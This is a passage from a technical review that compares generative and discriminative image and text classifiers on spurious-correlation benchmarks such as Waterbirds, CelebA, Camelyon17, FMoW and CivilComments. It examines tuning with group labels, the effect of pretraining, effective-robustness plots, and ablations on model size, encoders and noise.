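LfF and JTT train without group labels but normally use them for tuning, so withholding the labels can still hurt both methods. Liu and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of models tuned for worst-group accuracy on the validation set with that of models tuned for average accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
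|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

JTT's first network, for example, has to train long enough to learn the shortcut, but not so long that it memorises the exceptions, because then it makes no errors and its list of errors is empty. On Waterbirds, the best stopping point was between 40 and 60 passes through the data. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that point, since the minority groups barely affect it.

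ERM also benefits from group labels during model selection. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method and ran each combination five times. Choosing by worst-group validation accuracy, they got 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ERM and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% for the same kind of network. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered mean worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a benchmark of sentence pairs from 73.5% to 57.9% for ERM, from 76.2% to 63.1% for RWY, and from 74.1% to 54.4% for JTT, which fell from slightly above ERM to below it.

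Whether it is fair to withhold group labels depends on what the classifier is for. If the shortcut is known, even a few labels can help a lot. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on only 119 validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should train on them as well as tune with them. But if nobody has noticed the shortcut, there are no groups to label. Li and colleagues' comparison covers only this second case, so a hospital with a known staining problem would need a different comparison.

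Class-balanced accuracy can recover a little of the lost information. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA validation set but get 3.0% of the weight in class-balanced accuracy, because they are 6% of blond people and the blond class gets half the weight. Misclassifying every blond man would therefore lower class-balanced accuracy by only three points.

On Waterbirds, however, selecting models by class-balanced accuracy can use group information even without group labels. The official validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so class-balanced accuracy on it is almost exactly the mean of the four group accuracies. To measure in-distribution accuracy, experimenters need to hold out some training images or weight the validation groups by their training proportions.

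### How much pretraining matters

On Waterbirds, Li and colleagues' ERM classifier had 32.2% worst-group accuracy, and their generative classifier had 79.4%. Most papers on this benchmark start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and report much higher accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining by training the same network with and without it. Their DFR results use group labels from the validation set.

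| Starting weights | ERM, Waterbirds | DFR, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | DFR, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet, only the last layer trained | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On CelebA, a network trained from scratch has learned to recognise blond hair, and retraining its last layer with DFR, which uses group labels, raises worst-group accuracy by 45 points. The lack of group labels therefore limits the discriminative baseline on this dataset. On Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch reaches only 53.9% even with DFR, because it has not learned much from the 4,795 training images about birds that a new last layer could use.

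This makes Li and colleagues' result on Waterbirds more impressive in one way, because their generative classifier had no group labels and still scored 25 points above Kirichenko and colleagues' from-scratch DFR, although the two experiments differ in training details. It also means that a large part of the advantage may come from learning more from a small dataset rather than from relying less on the background.

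*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason to train from scratch anyway. ConvNext Large, a bigger and newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94% on Waterbirds with DFR before its feature layers were trained on any Waterbirds images. Training them on Waterbirds raised this to only 94.3%. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in the larger ImageNet, so the network had already been trained to recognize them. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. An experiment on the effect of the training objective has to remove the contribution of pretraining somehow.

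Because of this restriction, Li and colleagues' claim of state-of-the-art results on five benchmarks holds only among classifiers trained from scratch without group labels. Izmailov and colleagues had already reported 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA using pretrained networks and DFR, compared with 79.4% and 69.4% for the generative classifier. They also cite a leaderboard entry of 47.6% on FMoW, where the generative classifier scored 35.8%. On CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% using DFR and the pretrained language model BERT, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

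Li and colleagues compared their generative classifier with one pretrained network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images and fine-tuned on CelebA. Pretraining reduced the generative classifier's lead in worst-group accuracy at a given ID accuracy, but most of that lead remained. They call the comparison unfair to their own method, which was not trained on those extra images.

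This test was also easiest to pass on CelebA. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, pretraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 7 points on CelebA and by 68 on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that training from scratch reduced performance much less on CelebA than on Waterbirds or FMoW. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier's 79.4% falls between the 74.9% and 85.5% that different experimenters got from a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM. That is respectable for a model trained on fewer than 5,000 photographs, but it would not give anyone with access to pretrained weights a reason to switch.

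### Generating training images instead

A diffusion model can also help a discriminative classifier by generating the training images it lacks. The finished classifier is still an ordinary ResNet-50, so it takes little compute to run.

*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) edits existing photographs. In a picture of a landbird in a forest, for example, a segmentation model finds the bird and Stable Diffusion paints a waterbird in its place, guided by a new text token fitted beforehand to 20–40 example images. The method then discards edits that appear to have failed, judging by how an ERM classifier responds to them, and retrains that classifier on the real images and the remaining edits. Without the fitted tokens, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.0% to 88.9%.

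*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) takes a similar approach that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. It uses CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on captioned pictures, to sort the training images of each class into clusters. The clusters tend to separate the backgrounds. According to the true labels, 94% of the Waterbirds images had the most common background of their cluster. Stable Diffusion learns a token for each cluster and generates extra images, mostly for the rare clusters. It also generates a small balanced set, which replaces the group-labelled images in DFR.

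| | DDB | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| ERM in the same experiments, Waterbirds and CelebA | 74.6% and 42.2% | 73.2% and 44.6% |
| Group labels | Validation set, for tuning and optionally for choosing example images | None |
| Pretrained models | ResNet-50, Stable Diffusion 2, text-guided segmentation | ResNet-50, Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP |

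Most of SAGE's gain on Waterbirds seems to come from retraining the last layer. Adding the targeted images to the training set raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while adding the same number of generic Stable Diffusion images lowered it to 70.5%. Retraining only the last layer on the synthetic balanced set, without adding images to the training set, gave 88.6% at the best set size and 84.1% and 85.9% at two others. It is hard to choose the size without group labels.

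SAGE beats Li and colleagues' generative classifier by 10 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA, and neither method uses group labels. But SAGE draws on three pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't establish that generating images is a better use of a diffusion model than scoring them. Testing that would require giving both methods the same diffusion model, whether pretrained or not. For someone who just wants a robust bird classifier, SAGE is still more accurate and takes far less compute to run.

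### A checklist for comparisons

1. Did both classifiers learn from the same data, including any images used to refit a last layer? Izmailov and colleagues got 50.6% on FMoW with DFR, but they fitted the last layer to images newer than the training set, which helps with a shift over time.
2. What pretrained parts does each method contain? Helper models count as well as starting weights. Even Li and colleagues' diffusion model works on images compressed by a pretrained encoder.
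3. Which accuracy, on which images, decided the hyperparameters and the stopping point? "No group labels in training" often leaves room for group labels in tuning.
4. Do both classifiers treat the classes as equally common? If the generative classifier uses a uniform prior, RWY is a fairer opponent than ERM. On CelebA, the generative classifier leads ERM by 18.9 points and RWY by 0.5.
5. How much tuning did each method get? Li and colleagues tried three network sizes, four learning rates and four weight decays (a form of regularisation) for their discriminative image classifiers, and left the diffusion model at its default settings. This favours the baselines if anything. Tuning can matter a great deal: in one of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a tenfold increase in weight decay lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 24.1%.
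6. How many random seeds are behind each number? Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.7 points for JTT on CelebA over five runs. Li and colleagues' main table gives single values without error bars. That is no obstacle to believing a 47-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds, but a lead of half a point on CelebA could come down to a single portrait.

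## What the benchmark results show, dataset by dataset

Li and colleagues' generative classifier had the highest accuracy under shift on all five of their main benchmarks. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from half a point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds. On two datasets, it lost accuracy on ordinary test data.

Each cell below gives ID accuracy first and accuracy under shift second, in percent. The second number is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, and worst-region accuracy in later years for FMoW.

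| Benchmark | ERM | LfF | JTT | RWY/DFR (class-balanced) | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
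| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

LfF and JTT, which are designed to counter shortcuts, did worse than plain ERM on CelebA and Camelyon17. Both methods depend heavily on group labels for tuning and had none here, which makes this less surprising. ERM and RWY/DFR have identical scores on Camelyon17 because tumour and normal patches are already equally common there, so there is nothing to reweight.

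### Reading the plots of ID against OOD accuracy

The table compares one classifier per method. Li and colleagues also plotted worst-group or OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many classifiers. Generative classifiers above the line formed by the discriminative ones have effective robustness.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studied such lines using more than 3,000 trained models. On several datasets, changing the network size, regularisation, amount of training data or training time moved a model along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line as neural networks.

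They also give a simple model in which a line appears. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and moves the means in a random direction. In high dimensions, every linear classifier that was trained without knowledge of that direction then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_ID),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With α/γ = 0.7, for example, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 82% OOD, and one with 97% gets about 91%. It makes no difference how anyone trained them.

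The relation can fail when the shift targets a weakness of the classifiers. Shortcut benchmarks are closer to this case, because worst-group accuracy focuses on the images where the shortcut is misleading. So a classifier that relies less on the shortcut than others with the same ID accuracy should appear above the line.

In Li and colleagues' plots, the generative classifiers lie on the line for Waterbirds and FMoW, and above it for CelebA, CivilComments, and possibly Camelyon17.

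| Benchmark | Lead under shift | ID difference | Position in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +46.5 | +6.0 | On the line |
| Camelyon17 | +12.5 | +3.1 | Possibly above |
| FMoW | +4.0 | +10.7 | On the line |
| CivilComments | +3.3 | −10.8 | Above |
| CelebA | +0.5 | −2.9 | Above |

Each of the two middle columns compares the generative classifier with the best baseline in that column, so the baseline method may differ between them. The generative classifier gains most on a dataset where it shows no effective robustness, and least on the two datasets where its effective robustness is clearest.

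The image plots contain less evidence than the number of points suggests. Every discriminative point is a separate training run, but the diffusion points for each dataset are checkpoints from a single run, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. Miller and colleagues found that ordinary networks stay on the line throughout training on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs) and FMoW, so checkpoints are a reasonable way to trace a line there. This is less clear for CelebA, where the plot may compare a half-trained diffusion model with a fully trained ResNet of the same ID accuracy. The CivilComments plot doesn't have this problem, since its generative points come from separately trained language models.

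### Waterbirds: a large gain, mostly from learning more about birds

The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.9% for the best baseline, a difference too large for noise to plausibly explain. Li and colleagues trained another diffusion model with a much simpler image encoder, and its worst-group accuracy was 61.7%, still 29 points above the best baseline.

It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from relying less on the background. If Li and colleagues' ID scores weight the groups by their training shares, all four baselines did worse than the background-only rule, which scores 95.0%. In that case, ERM misclassified 11.2% of images, but only 5% belong to minority groups, so at least 6% of all images were majority images that ERM got wrong even though the background pointed to the right answer.

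A network that makes so many errors on easy images has learned neither the bird nor the background shortcut very well, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' from-scratch results. The diffusion classifier's 96.8% is higher than the background alone would allow, so it must have learned something about birds.

The generative classifier relies on the background less than the baselines do in absolute terms: the gap between its ID and worst-group accuracy is 17 points, compared with 57 for ERM. But according to the line in the plot, a discriminative classifier that reached 96.8% ID accuracy would have a similarly small gap. The result is therefore good evidence that generative training makes better use of a small dataset, but weak evidence that it is especially resistant to shortcuts.

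The claim that Waterbirds shows no effective robustness is less secure than the size of the gain, because it depends on where the trend line lies at high accuracy. The four baselines in the table hardly show a trend. Their ID accuracy ranges from 86.4% to 90.8%, but their worst-group accuracy stays between 28.9% and 32.9%. A line fitted to these four points alone, on a logit scale, would give a worst-group accuracy of only about 39% at the generative classifier's ID accuracy of 96.8%, which would put the classifier 40 points above the line. However, four points from four different methods are a poor basis for a line, and Li and colleagues' plot has many more runs.

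Other groups' baselines are also much stronger. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 64.9% for ERM and 79.1% for LfF, and the LfF score is nearly the same as the generative classifier's. On a version of Waterbirds where every training image has the matching background, its ERM classifier reached 46.4%. That is 14 points more than Li and colleagues' ERM classifier, which had 240 training images with mismatched backgrounds. Differences in pretraining and model selection can account for gaps of this size.

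### FMoW: a better classifier, with the same sensitivity to time and region

On FMoW, the generative classifier beat the best baseline by 10.7 points in in-distribution accuracy but by only 4.0 points in worst-region accuracy. Its worst-region accuracy was 27 points lower than its in-distribution accuracy, compared with a 24-point gap for ERM.

The linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is much better established on FMoW than on Waterbirds. Miller and colleagues fitted a line to 162 models trained on FMoW and got an R² of 0.984, so ID accuracy accounted for nearly all of the variation in OOD accuracy on their transformed scale. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also fell on this line, with higher ID and OOD accuracy. Training a diffusion model thus has much the same effect on FMoW as pretraining or collecting more data. It improves classification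 of satellite images overall, and accuracy on later years and the worst region rises about as much as the line predicts.

A lead of 4 points is also about as large as the differences among the baselines. JTT's worst-region accuracy is 4.3 points higher than ERM's, though their ID accuracies are within a point of each other. The ID gain is harder to dismiss. Class balancing lowered ID accuracy by 11.8 points on this dataset, probably because it gives the rare categories among the 62 as much weight as the common ones.

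No shortcut has been identified in this dataset, so the generative classifier may have learned buildings and land use better, or it may have overfitted less to the training images. Li and colleagues suggest that less overfitting explains its in-distribution gains in general.

### Camelyon17: a large gain on a noisy benchmark

The generative classifier was 90.8% accurate at the new hospital, compared with 78.3% for ERM, so it made less than half as many errors.

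The difficulty with Camelyon17 is that accuracy at the new hospital varies so much between models. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and simpler models on the dataset and found that those with about 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, but ImageNet pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

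Koh and colleagues' standard deviation of 6.4 points between ERM runs gives a rough idea of how unusual a 12.5-point lead is. If the generative classifier varies as much as ERM, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.4 × √2), so the lead would be about 1.4 standard deviations and could be luck. If the generative classifier varies much less, the lead would be about two standard deviations.

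The diffusion model with the simpler encoder scored even higher at the new hospital (93.8%), which is some evidence against luck. But Li and colleagues found that one diffusion model did significantly worse there than another less than a fifth of its size. Choosing the right size would be hard with data only from the original hospitals.

The OOD test patches also come from only ten slides at one hospital, a problem that more runs would not solve. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so a classifier that happens to suit this hospital's stain will get thousands of similar patches right at once. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making several altered copies of a small number of images. Using such copies in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than using them in the training set.

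The same variation undermines the claim of effective robustness. Li and colleagues draw a line through their discriminative models, and the generative checkpoints seem to follow a better trend, but they describe the results as noisy and the effect as only potential. Being above the line is weak evidence of effective robustness when discriminative models with the same ID accuracy are spread over a range of 45 points. The generative classifier's 90.8% is near the top of the range that Miller and colleagues found for ordinary models.

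### CelebA: above the line, but tied with class balancing

On CelebA, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 18.9 points higher than ERM's but only 0.5 points higher than RWY's, a difference of about one image if the worst group is blond men. RWY also had higher ID accuracy (94.1% against 91.2%) and takes far less compute to run, so it is the better choice of the two for this task.

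Li and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the plot. At any given ID accuracy, their generative classifier has better worst-group accuracy than the discriminative ones, so they expect it to outperform them if larger models or more data raise its ID accuracy. They did not train classifiers to test this prediction. In the table, the generative classifier's overall accuracy is slightly lower, and its worst-group accuracy is no better than the best baseline's.

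The classifier may be above the line because it relies less on gender, or because the uniform prior makes it predict "blond" more often. The prior can raise it above the line without changing how it uses gender. Giving both kinds of classifier the same prior before plotting them would make the test clearer.

Li and colleagues offer some direct evidence about gender. They generated pictures of blond people from the same starting noise at successive checkpoints, and the last checkpoint produced a man. They take this as a sign that the model came to associate blond hair less with women as training went on. This is a useful way to inspect a generative classifier, and ResNets have no equivalent. But the samples all come from one fixed noise, so counting the men among a few thousand generated pictures would be more convincing.

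### CivilComments: a small gain at a high cost

On CivilComments, the generative classifier improved worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points over RWY and 8.1 points over ERM, but its in-distribution accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ERM. On a test set of 133,782 comments, that difference is about 14,400 more errors.

Average accuracy is misleading on this dataset, however. About 89% of comments are non-toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would beat the generative classifier by 9 points, even though it would be useless for moderation. ERM beats that program by less than 2 points. The loss of ID accuracy would be acceptable if the extra errors mostly sent harmless comments to a human moderator, but not if the system deleted comments automatically.

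The generative classifier's trade-off looks worse when compared with RWY. RWY raised worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points over ERM and lost only half a point of ID accuracy. The generative classifier gained another 3.3 points on the worst group, but its average accuracy was 10.3 points lower. The 3.3-point gain is also uncertain, because sampling alone gives each classifier's accuracy a standard error of about 2 points in a group of 520 comments, the size of the smallest test group.

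The generative classifiers lie above the line here too, but a uniform prior could produce some of that effect, and the shortcut is weak. Later experiments on the same dataset produced contrary results.

### Living-17 and Entity-30: effective robustness without a shortcut

In an appendix, Li and colleagues trained diffusion classifiers from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30 and tested them on subclasses that were absent from training. For discriminative baselines, they used the scores Santurkar and colleagues published in 2020 for networks ranging from the early AlexNet to the more accurate DenseNet-121, rather than training their own.

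Some of these networks had undergone training intended to make them more robust. Santurkar and colleagues tried four methods:

- adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly in the way that most increases the network's loss
- restyled images, which make texture a less useful cue and so encourage the network to use shape
- Gaussian noise added to the images
- erasing a random block of each image

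Adversarial training and erasing blocks of the image helped a little but sometimes lowered in-distribution accuracy. Training on restyled images hurt, which suggests that texture is a useful cue for recognising new subclasses. None of the methods increased the proportion of accuracy retained under the shift by more than a few percentage points.

The generative classifiers lie above the line formed by these networks on both datasets, and the effect is much stronger on Entity-30. This may be better evidence of effective robustness than the CelebA and CivilComments results, because Santurkar and colleagues gave every superclass the same number of subclasses, so the classes are roughly balanced and a uniform prior should make little difference. Using baselines from 2020 is also less of a problem than it seems, because newer networks or more tuning would probably raise accuracy on both axes, and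 Miller and colleagues' results on other datasets suggest that such changes mostly move models along the line.

Baselines from the same experiment would still be better, because the two groups' training procedures differ in many ways, any of which might affect how well a classifier handles new subclasses. The diffusion points are again checkpoints from one run per dataset.

Li and colleagues do not explain why the effect is stronger on Entity-30. One possible reason is that models train on four of the eight subclasses in each Entity-30 superclass, but only two of the four in each Living-17 superclass. A model can learn more about what fruits have in common from four kinds of fruit than it can about bears from two kinds of bear. But the datasets also differ in size and in how broad their categories are.

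Neither dataset has a misleading cue, so the plots measure a more general ability to recognise new subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer of ordinary networks on images of the new subclasses raised accuracy significantly, though not to the level of networks trained entirely on those images. So the ordinary networks had already learned many of the right features, but combined them in a way that suited the old subclasses. A generative classifier may combine its features in a way that transfers better, which would fit Li and colleagues' explanation, but the plots can't show whether it does this or learns better features.

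### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of the full image comparison, with diffusion models and discriminative baselines trained from scratch on the same data. Sudakov and colleagues come closest, with autoregressive classifier results on CelebA and FMoW that suggest the scores there are not specific to diffusion models. But generative classifiers have their smallest leads on these two image benchmarks, so a replication would be most useful on Waterbirds and Camelyon17.

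A replication could also separate the effect of the training objective from that of the network architecture. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues argue in *Generative vs Discriminative?* that evidence for shortcut avoidance often confuses the two. Li and colleagues' image experiments are open to this objection because every generative classifier is a U-Net and every discriminative one in the main table is a ResNet.

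The nearest independent test of reliance on backgrounds gave the opposite result. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions. The two use the same text encoder, so they differ mainly in how they score an image against a label. The test used 20 classes from ImageNet-B, a set of photographs with altered backgrounds, some of which suit the object while others clash with it in colour or texture. The diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the background changed.

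One possible reason is that the score is the squared error over the whole image. Every region contributes, so a large background can outweigh a small object if the label affects how well the model predicts the background. Fathi and colleagues found a similar problem with size in images of several objects, where the diffusion classifier was much more likely than OpenCLIP to accept a caption that was wrong about a small object but right about the largest one.

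These results do not directly contradict the Waterbirds result. Fathi and colleagues used large pretrained models without training them on the benchmark, so their classifier's associations between objects and backgrounds came from Stable Diffusion's training data. Li and colleagues trained on a few thousand images and compared their model with a ResNet that had barely learned to recognise birds. But Stable Diffusion did considerably worse than OpenCLIP on ImageNet-B, which suggests that scoring the whole image is not enough to make a classifier ignore backgrounds.

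## Testing explanations for the difference

The generative classifiers in Li and colleagues' image experiments differ from the discriminative ones in more than their training objective. They are much larger, work on the output of a pretrained encoder, and process noisy copies of the images in both training and testing. Any of these differences could explain better benchmark results, as could a side effect of generative training other than reduced reliance on shortcuts.

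### Model size

The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, and ResNet-50 has 26 million. To test whether size explains the results, Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, trying a range of learning rates and weight decays for each. The larger networks did no better than ResNet-50 on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did not improve on ResNet-101. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the discriminative one, with 42 million parameters against 67 million.

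Discriminative classifiers are therefore unlikely to catch up just by being made larger. But ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters, so the test stops far short of 395 million. It also doesn't show that a generative classifier could do as well with fewer parameters. Li and colleagues found that larger generative models did significantly better on FMoW and CivilComments, on both ordinary and shifted test data. Generative training may need a large model to work well, even if a larger ResNet does no better than a smaller one.

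A diffusion model with 26 million parameters would be a good test of whether model size explains the difference. The closest result is on Camelyon17, where a small diffusion model did better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. If the larger one was the standard 395-million-parameter model, the smaller one had about 72 million parameters, not many more than ResNet-152. But accuracy at the new hospital varies so much between runs that this result is weak evidence for or against size as the explanation.

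A ResNet with more layers still differs in structure from a U-Net, and nobody trained the same U-Net to output labels directly. The discriminative networks also trained on random crops, a standard data augmentation. On Waterbirds, a crop can remove most of the bird and leave a picture of a lake labelled "waterbird", which would encourage a network to use the background. Training the ResNets without crops would show whether this matters.

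### The pretrained image encoder

Li and colleagues trained their diffusion models from scratch, but on images that a pretrained encoder had compressed from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The encoder had learned from other images, so it might have given the generative classifier information that the ResNets lacked.

They tested this by replacing the encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method, fitted separately to each training set. They divided each image into 8-by-8-pixel patches, each containing 192 numbers, and used PCA to find the four linear combinations of those numbers that vary most between patches. The compressed image is the same size as the encoder's, but this method uses no outside data. The table gives Li and colleagues' ID accuracy first and accuracy under shift second, in percent.

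| Benchmark | Pretrained encoder | PCA encoder | Change under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.8 / 79.4 | 93.8 / 61.7 | −17.7 |
| CelebA | 91.2 / 69.4 | 91.3 / 71.1 | +1.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 98.3 / 90.8 | 98.7 / 93.8 | +3.0 |

Li and colleagues note that PCA did better on two of the three datasets and conclude that the pretrained encoder has no significant effect in a consistent direction. That is reasonable for CelebA and Camelyon17, but counting datasets doesn't account for the much larger change on Waterbirds. The CelebA gain amounts to three images if the worst group is blond men, and the Camelyon17 gain is less than half the standard deviation between ERM runs. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error nearly doubled with PCA, from 20.6% to 38.3%. If that group is the 642 waterbirds on land, the difference is about seven times its sampling error, although a second training run might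 give a somewhat different figure.

Replacing the encoder removes 17.7 points (38%) of the 46.5-point lead on Waterbirds, so the encoder explains only part of the lead. Outside data should help most on Waterbirds because its training set is so small.

We can't tell from the experiment whether pretraining is responsible, because PCA also differs from the original encoder in compressing every patch separately and linearly. It may therefore discard details of a bird's beak or feet that a better encoder would keep. Training an encoder of the original design on only the Waterbirds images would separate the two effects. Another useful control would be to train a discriminative network on the pretrained encoder's output.

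### Noise as data augmentation

A diffusion classifier is trained on noisy images and averages its scores over many noisy copies of each test image. Noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes, so it might lead a classifier to rely on shape even without a generative objective.

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested this idea with images that combine the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%. The paper compared ordinary ResNet-50s with classifiers built from three pretrained text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion, Imagen (a diffusion model that works directly on pixels) and Parti (an autoregressive model). OOD accuracy in the table is the average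 over 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

| Classifier | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |

Training ResNet-50 with noise closed half the gap in shape bias between it and Stable Diffusion, but raised its OOD accuracy by only one point. Adding noise at test time as well increased its shape bias further but made it much less accurate. Noise can therefore explain much of the preference for shape, but not the diffusion models' higher accuracy, which could also come from their far larger training sets. Parti reached 92% shape bias without diffusion noise, so high shape bias doesn't require it.

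It is hard to predict from this how noise would affect results on Waterbirds. Noise blurs feathers and leaves, but a lake is a large patch of colour that survives about as much noise as a duck's outline. Li and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion itself may make a classifier resistant to altered inputs, but they did not train their ResNets with diffusion noise. This explanation doesn't apply to CivilComments, because the language models use no noise.

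### Better features from modeling the text

Language models such as GPT-2 learn features useful for many tasks by predicting text. A generative classifier's advantage might likewise come from learning better features from the input, rather than from using p(x | y) to classify.

Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments by training one autoregressive architecture with three objectives, keeping the number of parameters the same:

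- For p(y | x), the class token comes after the comment, and the model learns only to predict that token.
- For p(x) and p(y | x), the class token stays at the end, but the model also learns to predict every token of the comment. This is a pseudo-generative classifier.
- For p(x | y), the class token comes first, and the model learns to predict the comment from it. This is the generative classifier.

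| Objective | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y \| x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y \| x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x \| y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Training a model to predict the comment as well as the label made no difference, so Li and colleagues reject the hypothesis that better features explain the advantage of generative classifiers.

The result also undermines a simple version of their own explanation, that a generative classifier is robust because it has to model the whole input. The second model has to do that too. By the chain rule of probability,

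p(x) p(y | x) = p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y),

so the second and third objectives describe the same joint distribution of comments and labels, apart from p(y), which does not depend on the comment. Perfect models would therefore agree here too, given the same prior, so the difference must lie in how imperfect models learn or in how they classify. When the label comes first, it can affect the prediction of every token, whereas a model that gets the label last can learn a great deal about comments without connecting it to toxicity.

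*Chroma-VAE* similarly argues that generative models alone are not enough to prevent shortcut learning in images. Its method relies on the fact that shortcuts tend to contain very little information. A single bit, for example, can record whether a background is water or land. The method trains a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, so that the shortcut ends up in a small part of the code. A second classifier then uses only the rest of the code.

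One weakness of the three-way comparison is the generative classifier's uniform prior, which may explain part of both its 26-point gain in worst-group accuracy and its 12-point loss in ID accuracy. Adding the log-prior to its scores might change few labels, because small per-token differences between the classes add up to a large gap in long comments. A better check would be to adjust each model's threshold until all three label the same share of comments toxic, then compare their worst-group accuracy.

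The other weakness is that the p(y | x) baseline here has only 35.7% worst-group accuracy, whereas ERM had 53.3% in the main comparison. This makes the generative advantage look three times as large (25.7 points instead of 8.1). Li and colleagues do not explain why the two baselines score so differently, but the models differ in several ways. The main baseline is a 67-million-parameter encoder, in which every token's representation can draw on the whole comment, while the model here processes the comment from left to right and predicts the label at the end.

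A different threshold could also account for much of the gap. The p(y | x) model has slightly higher ID accuracy than the main baseline (91.4% against 90.6%), as expected if it predicted "toxic" less often. In the made-up example used earlier to illustrate the class prior, moving the threshold enough to raise accuracy on toxic comments from 48% to 66% lowers average accuracy by only about one point. The two baselines differ in a similar way, with the main baseline 17.6 points higher on the worst group and 0.8 points lower on average.

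Kasa and colleagues obtained more favorable results for predicting the text and then the label. On CivilComments, their pseudo-generative GPT-2 had 52.9% worst-group accuracy with 30 million parameters and 54.0% with 120 million, compared with 43.3% and 42.2% for BERT models of the same sizes. However, GPT-2 and BERT are different architectures, and the experiment lacks the control that Li and colleagues included, a GPT-2 trained on p(y | x) alone.

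Kasa and colleagues' results also allow a closer comparison, between BERT and a pseudo-generative model that, like BERT, reads in both directions and learns to fill in masked words. The pseudo-generative model was ahead by 5.0 points at 30 million parameters, 2.0 at 120 million and 5.2 with pretrained weights. At 3.3 million parameters it failed completely on the worst group, where BERT scored 38.1%. These are single runs, so modeling the text may still give a small benefit, but one too small to explain a gap of 26 points.

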